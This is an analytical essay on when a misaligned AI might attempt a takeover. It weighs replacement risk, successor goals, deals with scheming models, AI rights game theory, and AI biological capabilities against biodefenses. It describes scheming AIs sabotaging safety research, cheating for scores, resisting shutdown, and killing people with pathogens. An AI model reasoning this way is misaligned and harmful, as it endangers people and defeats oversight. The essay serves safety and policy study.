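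Greenblatt thinks a late takeover is the most plausible kind, much like Shulman's scenario in which AIs behave well while people build computers and robots for them. The AIs might not act openly until their advantage was overwhelming and people had become an obstacle, or they might never need to. In another of Greenblatt's late scenarios, the United States and China build large robot armies to compete with each other, and the robots then seize power together.

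In Greenblatt's main early scenario, an AI with something like Shulman's "seed" of industry kills most people, possibly with biological weapons. He thinks AIs of roughly human ability could in principle do this if they were fast and very well coordinated, but he is less sure they could keep their own machinery running afterwards.

Biological weapons matter much more in the early scenario than in the late ones. Greenblatt noted that an AI that commands a robot army may not need a pathogen. Biodefenses are therefore most likely to stop the AIs that have some reason not to wait for better options.

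Greenblatt would like misaligned AIs to be under some pressure to act soon. He hopes to make them choose between making aggressive moves early and letting people get enough useful work out of them to become safe. If they move early, people may catch them, study what happened and convince others of the danger. Wiblin described this as making the AIs see that their window to act was closing, and Greenblatt agreed. He also warned that the trend could go the other way if AI capabilities grew faster than the safeguards.

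Pressuring a misaligned AI to act early makes most sense when a failed attempt would do little damage. If the AI rushes to sabotage a research project and people catch it, they can learn from the attempt with fairly little harm done. But an AI that rushes to release a pathogen could kill millions of people without ever gaining control of anything.

### One model and its successors

AI in general becomes more capable every year, but a particular model may not, because developers usually make progress by training a new model, which may have different goals. A model can therefore lose its chance to take over even as AI in general becomes more likely to succeed. If the most capable AI in three years will have a 50% chance of taking over, that doesn't help today's model unless it becomes that AI or the two share goals.

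Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) illustrates this with a fictional misaligned model called CoCo-Q. In March 2028, CoCo-Q wants to take power but knows it has no reasonable chance. It never attempts a takeover, and instead mostly does its job while occasionally sabotaging safety research. In December, its developers deploy CoCo-R, a more capable model that is also misaligned, which eventually leads to an AI takeover.

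CoCo-Q resembles the weak AI in the last row of the first table. It has little future, but its odds of success are too low to make an early attack worthwhile. A model already almost certain of success may attack soon, but it has no need to gamble. The prospect of replacement adds most to the danger from models in between, whose odds are good enough to make them prefer an attack to peace but who may be replaced before those odds improve.

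Faster AI progress can push such a model to act sooner. Ryan Greenblatt said in a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected AIs to fully automate AI research in about 2030 or 2031. His median expectation is that once AIs match the best human experts at this research, four or five years of progress will happen in a single year. That would greatly improve the prospects of later AIs and leave each model less time before a better one made it obsolete.

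New AI models already replace older ones in less time than it would take to build biodefenses. Greenblatt remembered Claude 3.7 Sonnet as one of the models from early 2025, and when he spoke to Patel roughly a year and a half later, its developer, Anthropic, had Mythos 5. Snyder-Beattie's crash programme for biodefense would take about two and a half years. A model that expects to be replaced after only 18 months has a stronger reason to worry about its successor than about the programme's completion.

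A misaligned AI that escaped from its developers would still face risks if it waited. The developers could no longer retire the escaped copy, but people could use newer models to hunt for it, and a newer misaligned model could take power first.

Even a model that isn't replaced can lose its goals, because its developers may keep training it. People might not care whether training replaced one strange goal with another, but for the AI this could be as bad as being replaced. A scheming AI performs well in training whatever its ultimate goals are, so training creates no pressure to change them. This is one argument for expecting them to last. But training also creates no pressure to preserve them, so they might drift as a side effect of other changes.

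### Would a successor share its goals?

An AI that cares about some outcome in the world doesn't have to bring it about itself. If its successor will want the same outcome, the AI can accept replacement and let the successor strike with better odds. This is a serious objection to the idea that the prospect of replacement makes an AI act sooner.

Suppose k is the chance that the successor shares the AI's goals, and that a successor which does would also have a 50% chance of success later. The chance that someone will still be pursuing those goals at the later date is then

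s + (1 − s)·k

This total replaces s in the decision rule. In the case where the AI struck because it had only a 20% chance of lasting, the total must reach 25% for it to wait, so a k of just over 6% is enough. If the successor would be more capable and so more likely to succeed, an even smaller k would be enough.

There is some evidence that traits pass from one model to the next. Greenblatt told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Google DeepMind had found its Gemini models to be strangely depressed and prone to wailing about being failures. The models were picking up the trait from data used earlier in training, not from the latest round of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. They still picked it up after researchers removed every example that looked depressed. Greenblatt attributes this to companies training new models partly on data from old ones, so that each company's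 models tend to resemble one another.

Two models that share a gloomy manner may still have different goals. Redwood Research gives several reasons why a misaligned model should doubt that its successor will share its goals. Many goals could produce equally good behavior in training, so two misaligned models might end up with different ones by chance. Developers could make this more likely by deliberately changing the training data between generations. And if a model mainly cares about itself, an equally selfish successor would not help it.

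A model may not know its own goals well either. It might expect to change its mind after thinking about them longer, which makes it harder to predict whether another model would reach the same conclusions.

A misaligned model could still hope that a successor with different goals would reward it for its help. Redwood Research thinks this is usually less promising than a deal with people because people, unlike the successor, already exist and can negotiate. The model could also try to influence its successor's training. But its developers failed to give it the goals they intended, and it would have to do better in secret and with less feedback.

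That last difficulty may shrink as AIs do more to build their successors. Greenblatt thinks AIs running a company's research might pass misaligned goals on to the next model. If they do, they would have less to lose from being replaced than today's models, which have less influence over their successors.

An AI may also have to wait through several replacements. If each new model has a 60% chance of keeping its predecessor's goals, the chance that the original AI's goals survive three replacements is about 22%. That is just below the 25% needed to make waiting worthwhile in the illustration, so the AI would strike now even though each model was more likely than not to keep its predecessor's goals.

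### Do AIs plan that far ahead?

The calculation assumes an AI that cares about what happens months or years from now. Joe Carlsmith examined where such concern might come from in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether training could produce AIs that fake good behavior to gain power later. He distinguished goals that concern only what happens within an "episode" from goals that extend beyond it. An episode is roughly the period over which training rewards or punishes a model for the results of its actions.

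Training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything after the episode, and it penalizes a model that gives up reward now for something later. Developers can test for long-term goals by offering a model a choice between immediate reward and something later, though Carlsmith warns that this may fail once the model understands its situation. The model could then choose the immediate reward to protect a long-term goal.

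Long-term goals might still arise by accident. A model that learns to collect gold coins in training may not learn to limit that goal to the episode. It might also learn to finish a task within a certain number of steps rather than days, and those steps could take an hour in one setting and a year in another. Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty makes goals that outlast the episode somewhat more likely.

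Longer training tasks may also make long-term goals more likely, since they teach a model to think about distant consequences. But Carlsmith points out that even a month-long task creates no direct pressure to care about the next trillion years. Companies may also want AIs that pursue goals such as a year's profits. Since running many year-long training episodes would take too long, they might instead build agents that take long-term goals from their users. Such an agent could have a reason to plan ahead even if its training episodes were short.

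An AI has a preventive motive to attack before biodefenses are ready only if it cares about what happens after that point. An AI that cares only about its present task has no reason to wait for a better chance next year, or to hurry because a respirator stockpile will be complete in three years. It might still attack if taking control would help it before the task ends.

Most of the misbehavior that Greenblatt described in 2026 was aimed at nearer-term goals. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos tried to get malicious code into a public software project to help it complete the exercise, but the project's maintainer rejected it. Greenblatt thinks models increasingly seek high scores, even by cheating in ways that people never intended to encourage.

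Patel asked why an AI that wanted a high score would take over the world when it could just hack its developer's servers and change the score. Greenblatt answered that developers would keep closing off such shortcuts and training models not to use them. He said this might remove the problem, or it might favor models that play "the long game". He put the chance of an AI takeover by 2040 at around 35% to 40%, counting all the ways it could happen. He also said that many of the arguments behind such worries are hard to judge and that he might be getting a lot of them wrong.

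No one has confirmed a case of an AI biding its time, but this is only modestly reassuring. Carlsmith noted that the best evidence for such an AI would be to catch one, but the AI would be trying to avoid being caught.

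## Does a growing AI give people a reason to strike first, and could a bargain remove it?

People who suspect that an AI is misaligned also have to decide when to act. If they wait while it becomes more capable, their chance of stopping it falls, much as Germany's generals feared their chance of beating Russia would fall after 1914. Goldstein bases much of his argument about war between AI and humanity on this shift in power. He considers AIs with roughly human abilities, because much weaker ones would pose little risk and far stronger ones could treat people the way people treat an anthill.

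### How an AI's power could grow

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect people's odds to get worse. The first is that language models become predictably more accurate as developers train them with more data and computing power, a pattern that has held over many orders of magnitude. Companies have a financial reason to keep scaling them up, so people can foresee that their odds will get worse.

AI abilities can also appear suddenly. On some tests, models trained with less than a certain amount of computing power got almost nothing right, while larger models did much better. Fearon showed that gradual shifts in power leave room for concessions, but a sudden jump may not, so Goldstein thinks sudden gains could be among the most dangerous.

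The third is self-improvement. If AIs help build better AIs, each round of progress could speed up the next. Goldstein points out that no human power has ever faced a rival that could grow like this.

Goldstein says there is no obvious way to convert an AI's better test scores into a better chance of winning a war, which limits what his first two reasons can show. For example, an AI could improve quickly at programming and still depend on people for all its electricity.

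This uncertainty is also dangerous because disagreement about the odds can prevent a deal. People and AIs have no past war to learn from, and nobody fully understands how AI systems plan. Goldstein also expects many people to assume that AIs will always be docile. Those people would see no need to bargain, but they also wouldn't attack preventively, because they wouldn't notice that their chance to do so was disappearing.

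Goldstein treats AI as one side that keeps growing, which fits a series of successive models better than a single model. If people shut down one misaligned model and its developers train another, the shutdown may gain people only a few months.

### Why people may strike without being afraid

People can have a reason to shut down an AI even if they don't fear it. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems are legally the property of the companies that make them, and that software companies routinely replace products that work badly. If an AI shares 40% of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the owner will want the replacement. As long as people can reliably control the AI, they lose very little by replacing it.

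Shutting down an AI becomes riskier once it might be able to fight back. The company gains a better product, but the AI may retaliate against anyone it expects to side with the company, which could mean everyone. If it retaliated with a pathogen, most of the victims would have had no say in the shutdown. A company that weighs only its own losses may therefore shut the AI down too readily.

### Reciprocal fear

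A side that is growing stronger would normally do better to wait. But Goldstein notes that it may strike preemptively if it expects its declining rival to launch a preventive attack.

Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of taking over today and would have a 60% chance next year, but only a 5% chance if people moved against it first. Waiting gives it better odds unless it thinks people are at least 55% likely to move against it during the year. People who know this have a reason to hide their plans, and if the AI expects that, their silence won't reassure it.

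Schelling called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". He imagined a householder with a gun who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

In Schelling's story, both men can see that they have an opponent, whereas people may not know that an AI is misaligned. The mutual fear could start when someone finds good evidence that the AI is misaligned. Researchers who find such evidence may therefore want safeguards in place before they announce it.

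Biodefenses can reduce the fear on the human side. If people expect to survive a biological attack next year, they risk less by waiting to check whether an AI is misaligned. But they may also be more willing to shut it down once they are sure it is.

### Preventive attack between states

Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies the same reasoning to countries. He thinks the only country to develop superintelligent AI would be more than 50% likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no one else could constrain it. It could then break any treaty it had signed, so its rivals might prefer to attack before it gained that lead, even if they would have been happy to share the benefits under a promise they could trust.

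According to Delaney, this is essentially the argument of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of such AI.

Some readers disagreed with Delaney in the comments. One, who had spent time investigating the question, put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10%, mainly because it is so hard to destroy a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Another expected advanced AI to look like a harmless commercial product for a long time, so rivals would see it more as they once saw military computers than as they saw nuclear weapons. In that case, governments might not attack even if Delaney is right about the danger, because they act on the threats they perceive.

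A plan to strike a rival's data centers could also set off the conflict discussed here. If a misaligned AI running in those data centers learned of the plan, it would have the same reason to act at once as an AI that expected its developers to switch it off.

### Slower growth and better measurement

To address power shifts, Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AIs from improving other AIs. People's odds of winning a conflict would then fall more slowly, so they would have less reason to strike early. He also proposes investing in better tests of the capabilities that matter in a conflict, research on how AI systems reason, and war games, so that both sides estimate the odds similarly.

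Better measurement could backfire if the tests showed that people would lose control within a year, because they might then attack sooner than they would have without the tests. Delaney worries that openness between states could backfire in the same way, though he expects that it would reduce the risk of war on balance.

An AI may not agree to a limit on its growth. Goldstein's examples are bargains over a right to self-improvement and over an off-switch. An AI that accepts an off-switch has less power to insist on its terms in the next negotiation. A limit is therefore easier to impose before AIs can resist it.

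A limit on growth can also change which side has the preventive motive. In the first section's example, a growing AI expected its chance of taking over to rise from 20% to 40% despite complete biodefenses. If people stop its growth and keep building biodefenses, that chance drops to 5%, which gives people less reason to strike early and the AI more. The limit can still be worth imposing because it leaves the AI much less likely to win, but the risk of the AI striking could be higher in the months after it takes effect.

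Goldstein's third cause of war affects how destructive a war would be. Human enemies often observe limits, such as sparing civilians or not using certain weapons, partly because each side can answer a violation in kind, but people couldn't answer an AI's pathogen in kind. Goldstein suggests creating symmetry artificially, for instance by giving AIs their own territory or publishing a list that matches each human city to a group of AI computers. Like other threats of punishment, the list might do little to deter an AI.

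### Making peace worth more

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs more to lose. They describe the present situation between humans and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked. They chose the numbers below for illustration, and only the order of the payoffs matters.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
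|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

An "attack" by people includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. Salib and Goldstein assume that attacking first is a large advantage and that the most is destroyed when both sides attack. If people attack, the AI's payoff is 1,000 if it also attacks and zero if it doesn't. If people don't attack, its payoff is 5,000 if it attacks and 3,000 if it doesn't. People face the same choice. Threatening the AI with legal penalties doesn't change its choice, because it already expects people to shut it down.

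Protecting AIs from deletion could keep the peace, but that peace would be fragile. In one version of the game, people make an AI work for them but don't delete it. The AI gets 1,500 and people get 3,500, and neither side can do better by changing course. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people can't give the AI enough to keep it obedient and still prefer the arrangement to leaving it alone. People also give something up by protecting the AI, so it may doubt that the protection will last. If people expect the AI to become more powerful, they have a further reason to withdraw the protection while they still can.

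Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Courts can enforce small trades like this, but they couldn't enforce a contract not to fight, because no court would be left to do so after one side had won. Both sides gain from each trade. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a successful attack.

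That total counts a trade in the distant future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that if later trades counted for less, the two sides would generally just need more of them. But no number of trades is enough if their value falls too quickly. If each trade counts for 1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 300.

The risk of replacement has a similar effect. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance of lasting through each six-month period, as in the last section, and gets nothing more once it is replaced. If it makes 1,000 trades per period, it expects about 13,000 from trading, so peace is the better choice. If it makes 100, it expects only about 1,300. Trading rights would therefore be worth little to a model that expects to be replaced before using them much, unless they also protect it from replacement.

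Even when trade is worth more than a successful attack, each side must still trust the other not to attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their improved game has two stable outcomes, lasting trade and mutual attack. If trade is worth 5,100 to each side, either side does better to attack if it thinks the other is more than 9% likely to do so. If trade is worth 10,000, the threshold is 83%. Rights make peace less sensitive to the fear Schelling described, but only if the gains from trade are large.

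Among people, trade seems to help keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. But trade can also give one side leverage over the other, as it did in 1941, when Japan depended on American oil.

### When trade would stop protecting people

An AI has less reason to keep the peace if it can win with few losses or has nothing to gain from human work. Salib and Goldstein think human work could remain useful to an AI for a long time. Even an AI that was better than people at everything might hire them for lesser tasks so that it could spend its own computing time on more valuable ones. It no longer has this reason to hire people if it runs short of something they need to live, such as energy, because it might then lose more by keeping them alive than it gained from their work.

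A pathogen could bring the first condition closer to being met. Salib and Goldstein include the destruction of factories and other resources among the losses that discourage an AI from fighting, but a pandemic kills people without destroying machines. Good biodefenses would make it less likely that an AI could win with few losses, which would help keep trade attractive.

An AI with property could also become more dangerous, since it could spend its earnings on weapons or computing power and attack later with better odds. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons or political influence. They would also deny AIs any general right to privacy or to copy themselves. They argue that, for AIs of middling power, rights at worst delay a war that would otherwise come at once. This argument follows from their model, in which war is practically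 certain without rights. If an AI would have stayed peaceful anyway, giving it wealth could create a danger. A delay is still worth having if people use it to finish their biodefenses.

### Paying weak AIs to cooperate

Redwood Research proposes deals with misaligned AIs that are too weak to take over, meaning those with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. People would compensate such an AI for revealing its misalignment, no longer sabotaging safety research and reporting the security flaws it knows about. The main purpose is to learn of the danger before deploying a stronger model.

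A company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools to check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI could then spend it on any harmless purpose, such as a cause it cared about or computing time to think about its own values.

Some AIs might accept modest terms. An AI that cares about its own well-being, or about animal welfare, may not need control of the whole future. Even one that wants as much as possible might prefer a small, fairly safe share to a 1% chance of everything.

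An AI with a better chance of taking over has to be offered much more. Suppose it cares only about its share of the future and has a 20% chance of taking it all by force. If it thinks people are 50% likely to keep their promise, they would have to promise it more than 40% of the future. If it thinks they are 10% likely to keep it, no promise is large enough. Very generous offers are also harder to believe. The AIs most likely to rush an attack before biodefenses are ready are therefore among the hardest to satisfy with a deal. The weakest AIs would accept one, but they were unlikely to attack anyway.

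A bargain may also be useful only briefly. If AI progress is fast, people may go within months from a model they can control without paying it to one so strong that their money would not influence it.

An AI has several reasons to doubt a promise. It can't own property or go to court, so someone could take its payment away after it had helped. A company can't bind later governments and may lack the authority to offer what the AI wants. Developers also train models on invented facts and test them in staged situations, so an AI may suspect the offer is a trap to make it reveal itself. Redwood Research thinks companies could earn some trust by paying promptly for help they can check at once, and by establishing when it is acceptable to lie to an AI.

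People also have reason to doubt that the AI would keep a deal. If it reports a security flaw, they can soon check the report, but they can't easily check a promise never to release a pathogen. A model may also behave differently in different settings, so other copies may not keep a deal that one copy accepts. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the agreement so that every copy knows of it, but a copy that knows of the agreement could still break it.

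Hardening reduces how much people need to offer the AI. If complete biodefenses cut its chance of winning from 20% to 5%, and it still thinks people are 50% likely to keep their side of the deal, an offer of just over 10% of the future would be enough. An AI that foresees this has a reason to bargain before the defenses are finished, when it can still ask for more. Whether it bargains or attacks depends partly on whether anyone has made it a credible offer.

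## Are AI's biological capabilities growing faster than biodefenses?

An attacker's chance of success rises as it becomes more capable and falls as its target becomes better defended. Whether an AI gains or loses by waiting therefore depends on whether its capabilities or the defenses improve faster, even if the defenses are still weak.

Economists write this kind of contest as a formula that turns each side's strength into a chance of winning. If A is the attacker's strength and D is the defender's, the simplest version gives the attacker a chance of

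p = A/(A + D)

Its odds of winning are then A to D, so they improve when A grows by a larger percentage than D and worsen when A grows by a smaller one.

In the first section's example, an AI has a 20% chance of taking over today and would have a 5% chance against complete biodefenses if it never improved. Its odds would fall from 1:4 to 1:19, so D grows by a factor of 4.75. The table shows how far growth in the AI's own strength over the same period would offset the growth in D.

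| Growth in the AI's strength | Chance of success against complete defenses | Effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | Much worse odds |
| 2 times | 10% | Worse odds |
| 4.75 times | 20% | No change |
| 12.7 times | 40% | Better odds |

The lower rows apply only to an AI that keeps pace with the best models. One that its developers will soon replace is closer to the top row, unless its successor shares its goals.

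Which side grows faster may also change over time. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* uses formulas of this type to model ground invasions and cyberattacks. In both, more investment by the two sides helps the attacker at low levels of investment and the defender at high levels. The models do not cover biological attacks, but if biology worked the same way, an AI's window would open for some years and then start to close, and the pressure to act would build around the turning point.

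A is also made up of several abilities, and a weakness in one can cancel out strength in the others. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of solving the scientific problems in an attack but only a 10% chance of getting the physical work done. If it needs both, its overall chance is 9%. Raising the scientific figure to 99% adds less than one percentage point to the total, while raising the physical figure to 20% doubles it. Most tests of AI in biology measure the scientific ability.

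### What the capability tests have found

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use existing weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* describes CB-2 as the point where a model could replace the extremely specialized experts that a well-resourced team would otherwise need.

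In its newest determination, Anthropic treats Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities, as it did Claude Opus 5 in July. It has not found that any model crosses CB-2, and it reached that conclusion again for Mythos 5.1. But the margin seems to be shrinking. *Claude Fable 5*, the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, calls the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and adds that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

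These findings are hard to turn into a growth rate. A threshold shows which side of a line a model is on, but not how far past it the model is or how fast capabilities are growing. Anthropic can also "treat" a model as CB-1 as a precaution. It is evaluating its own products, and its tests can fall behind them. The outside review of Mythos 5.1 found that Anthropic's case depended on labor-intensive evaluations. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from Claude Opus 4.8 in May.

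Other experts disagree about how dangerous current models are. Steph Guerra, who led RAND's August 2026 report on AI and bioweapons, told Axios that AI's biological capabilities were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) had already argued, based on examples of the guidance that models gave, that they could guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Those examples do not establish whether a user could carry out the guidance.

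The same gap affects the controlled trials cited in the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026). People with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they had access to a leading AI model, but they only had to write the plans, not carry them out.

### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to complete five hands-on tasks related to virus engineering, using a harmless virus. One group could search the internet but not use AI. The other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

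AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

AI may have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. It also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI help made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a wide plausible range from 0.74 times (a hindrance) to 2.62 times.

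Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted in a survey that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would finish the core tasks. So few people in either group finished them that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result makes a very large benefit from AI unlikely, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

The models were also more than a year old by autumn 2026, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with newer ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

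Unlike these novices, an AI acting alone would need people or machines to do the physical work. The trial was easier than a real attempt in that participants were given a laboratory and materials and never had to combine the tasks into one project.

In another respect it may have been harder. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not always tell when a model was wrong or work out what to ask next. The models often gave incorrect answers on one of the tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. An AI directing the work would not have to wait for a beginner to ask the right question, but it would still have to notice its own mistakes, and it could not teach a worker manual dexterity through messages.

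### General autonomy

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete without help with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote in *My response to AI 2027* that this length had recently been doubling about every seven months.

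Progress has since sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Anthropic are closer to four months. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the test can no longer measure the newest models reliably.

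METR's tasks mostly involve software, where a model can try something, see at once whether it worked and try again. In a laboratory, it can take days to learn that an experiment has failed. A 50% success rate also means that an AI that had to complete ten such tasks in a row, with one try at each, would succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

Anthropic reported in July that Claude Opus 5 was not close to being able to replace its research scientists and engineers. This is some evidence that today's models could not run a long, difficult project by themselves, even one done entirely on computers.

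### The state of biodefenses in 2026

Governments publish little about how many people each kind of defense would protect, but the available figures suggest that most of the hardening has not started.

Good respirators already exist. *The Four Pillars*, which sets out Snyder-Beattie's plan, estimates that reusable half-face models cut the particles a person inhales by a factor of 100 to more than 1,000, compared with 10 to 100 for disposable N95 masks. But few people own one, and during the Covid pandemic the US national stockpile did not have enough masks even for essential workers. When Snyder-Beattie spoke to 80,000 Hours in 2025, he was still looking for someone to lead the organisation that would make and distribute his proposed reserve.

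Standards for clean indoor air are mostly voluntary. ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for controlling airborne infections in buildings in 2023, but owners only have to follow it if a local authority adopts it. Few buildings have far-UVC lamps, which disinfect the air with a type of ultraviolet light that barely penetrates skin. Propylene glycol, whose vapor kills germs, is more plentiful. Snyder-Beattie said the United States had enough to treat almost all its industrial floor space around the clock, and many homes as well. But there is no plan for distributing it and showing people how to use it.

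Early detection depends on which test a laboratory runs. Many wastewater monitoring programmes use PCR, which detects only the genetic sequences it is designed to target. Sequencing everything in a sample can reveal an unknown virus, but it costs more and far fewer places do it. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the national wastewater monitoring programme's annual budget from about $125 million to about $25 million.

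Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against databases of dangerous sequences. This screening is a form of prevention, but like other defenses, it lowers an attacker's chance of success. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense considers it increasingly inadequate, because researchers showed in late 2025 that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins in ways that most commercial screening programs missed. The same researchers then released software patches that greatly improved detection, so this defense caught up quickly.

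A patch to screening software doesn't help if a company doesn't screen its orders. In June 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and others published an open letter supporting mandatory screening. The Commission noted in its July update that the US government also had no mandatory framework for testing AI models for biological risk before release.

In 2020, vaccine makers went from the published genome of the Covid virus to the first authorized vaccines in about 11 months, a record. Health organizations have since adopted a target of 100 days. But in August 2025 the US health department announced that it was winding down 22 projects worth nearly $500 million on mRNA vaccines, which are the fastest type to design.

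Private money is limited too. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had spent hundreds of millions on biosecurity by 2025, but most of its biosecurity budget was going to prevention. Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world worked full-time on strategies that would cover the worst biological catastrophes. In The Frontier's *Pox Populi with Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Charlie Petty, and Josh Wentzel*, he and two other specialists discussed why progress was lagging and investors were staying away.

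AI may speed up the parts of biodefense that depend most on information. The Commission expects it to help spot unusual patterns of disease, design drugs and vaccines, and trace where a pathogen came from. OpenAI launched a programme called Rosalind Biodefense in May 2026 to put its models to such uses. AI can shorten the search for a vaccine from months to days, but the factory would still take as long to fill the vials.

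### Comparing the two rates

No common scale exists for capability and defense, so comparing their growth rates can be misleading, even with the best available numbers. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 180-fold during the two and a half years that Snyder-Beattie's crash programme would take. If that programme took a country from no respirators to everyone wearing one, the number of particles passing between two people would fall 10,000-fold. That amounts to protection doubling about every ten weeks, so the defense appears to grow much faster.

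These two numbers can't be compared directly, because nobody has measured how much each change affects an AI's chance of taking over. An AI that can handle software tasks 180 times as long is not 180 times as likely to succeed, and people will not be wearing their respirators when a surprise attack begins. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) add in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* that AI can strengthen both attackers and defenders, which complicates the usual ways of judging the balance between them.

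As of autumn 2026, AI's biological capabilities are probably still growing faster than biodefenses, which have hardly improved. AI developers release better models every few months. Most defenses against an unknown pathogen are still proposals, and the United States has cut some of its funding for the others. An AI able to keep up with the best models would probably expect a biological attack to get easier over time, so biodefenses would give it no reason to hurry.

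This could be wrong if physical work is the bottleneck and AI is making little progress on it. The attacker's strength would then be growing far more slowly than test scores suggest, and even modest hardening could outpace it. A large new defense programme could also change the answer before it delivered any protection, because an AI deciding whether to wait would respond to the defenses it expects.

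### Does attack or defense win in the end?

Snyder-Beattie thinks that biology favors the defender once people have done everything they can to protect themselves. But the United States spent well over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine, which he estimates is 1,000 to 10,000 times what an attacker might spend. He can't think of another area of national security where the ratio is so lopsided.

But a defender willing to pay may still be able to protect most people. Walls and good filters stop microbes, and heat or ultraviolet light destroys them, whereas for most of the nuclear age a country could do almost nothing to stop incoming missiles, however much it spent. Snyder-Beattie argues that two people wearing respirators would be safe from each other even if one had measles, because the respirators would cut exposure 10,000-fold, which blocks essentially all the particles a person gives off. He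 is less sure about medicine. He calls the eventual balance between new pathogens and new treatments an open question, and only hopes that the defender will win.

His own worst case, mirror bacteria, also shows the limits of masks and walls. These hypothetical organisms would be made from mirror-image versions of the molecules in normal life, and many immune systems might fail to recognize them. They could persist in the soil and infect plants and animals as well as people. Filters could protect a family indoors but would not protect its food crops.

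RAND analysts reach a gloomier conclusion about the present. Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarizes a paper by Casey Aveggio and colleagues that identifies five differences between attack and defense. Four favor the attacker:

- Pathogens multiply faster than people can develop and distribute vaccines.
- Attacks cost much less than defenses.
- An attacker can choose one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or an engineered one, while defenders have to prepare for all of them.
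- An attacker can fail repeatedly and try again, while a single failure could be disastrous for the defender.

The fifth favors the defender because governments and companies have better tools and can work in the open. The analysts expect this advantage to shrink as the technology spreads.

Some of these differences look smaller when the attacker is a misaligned AI and the defense is a respirator. A respirator works against many pathogens and from the moment someone puts it on, so the attacker's speed and choice of pathogen matter much less. A terrorist group can try again after a failed plot, but a misaligned AI may get only one chance if people catch it. But the defender's better access to knowledge helps little against an AI with as much knowledge as the best experts.

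The two views are compatible, because the RAND analysts describe the balance today and Snyder-Beattie describes what people could achieve. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* quotes a similar view from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He sees an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology but thinks better technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defense.

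*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* is about the years before biodefenses are ready. Suppose that without AI, humanity would learn how to make an extinction-level pathogen within the next hundred years. If AI fits a century of science into a decade, that knowledge will arrive by 2036, even if every AI model refuses to help with weapons, and governments will have much less time to prepare. The essay argues that the balance between attack and defense doesn't matter here, because almost nobody could make such a pathogen today and the ability can only increase.

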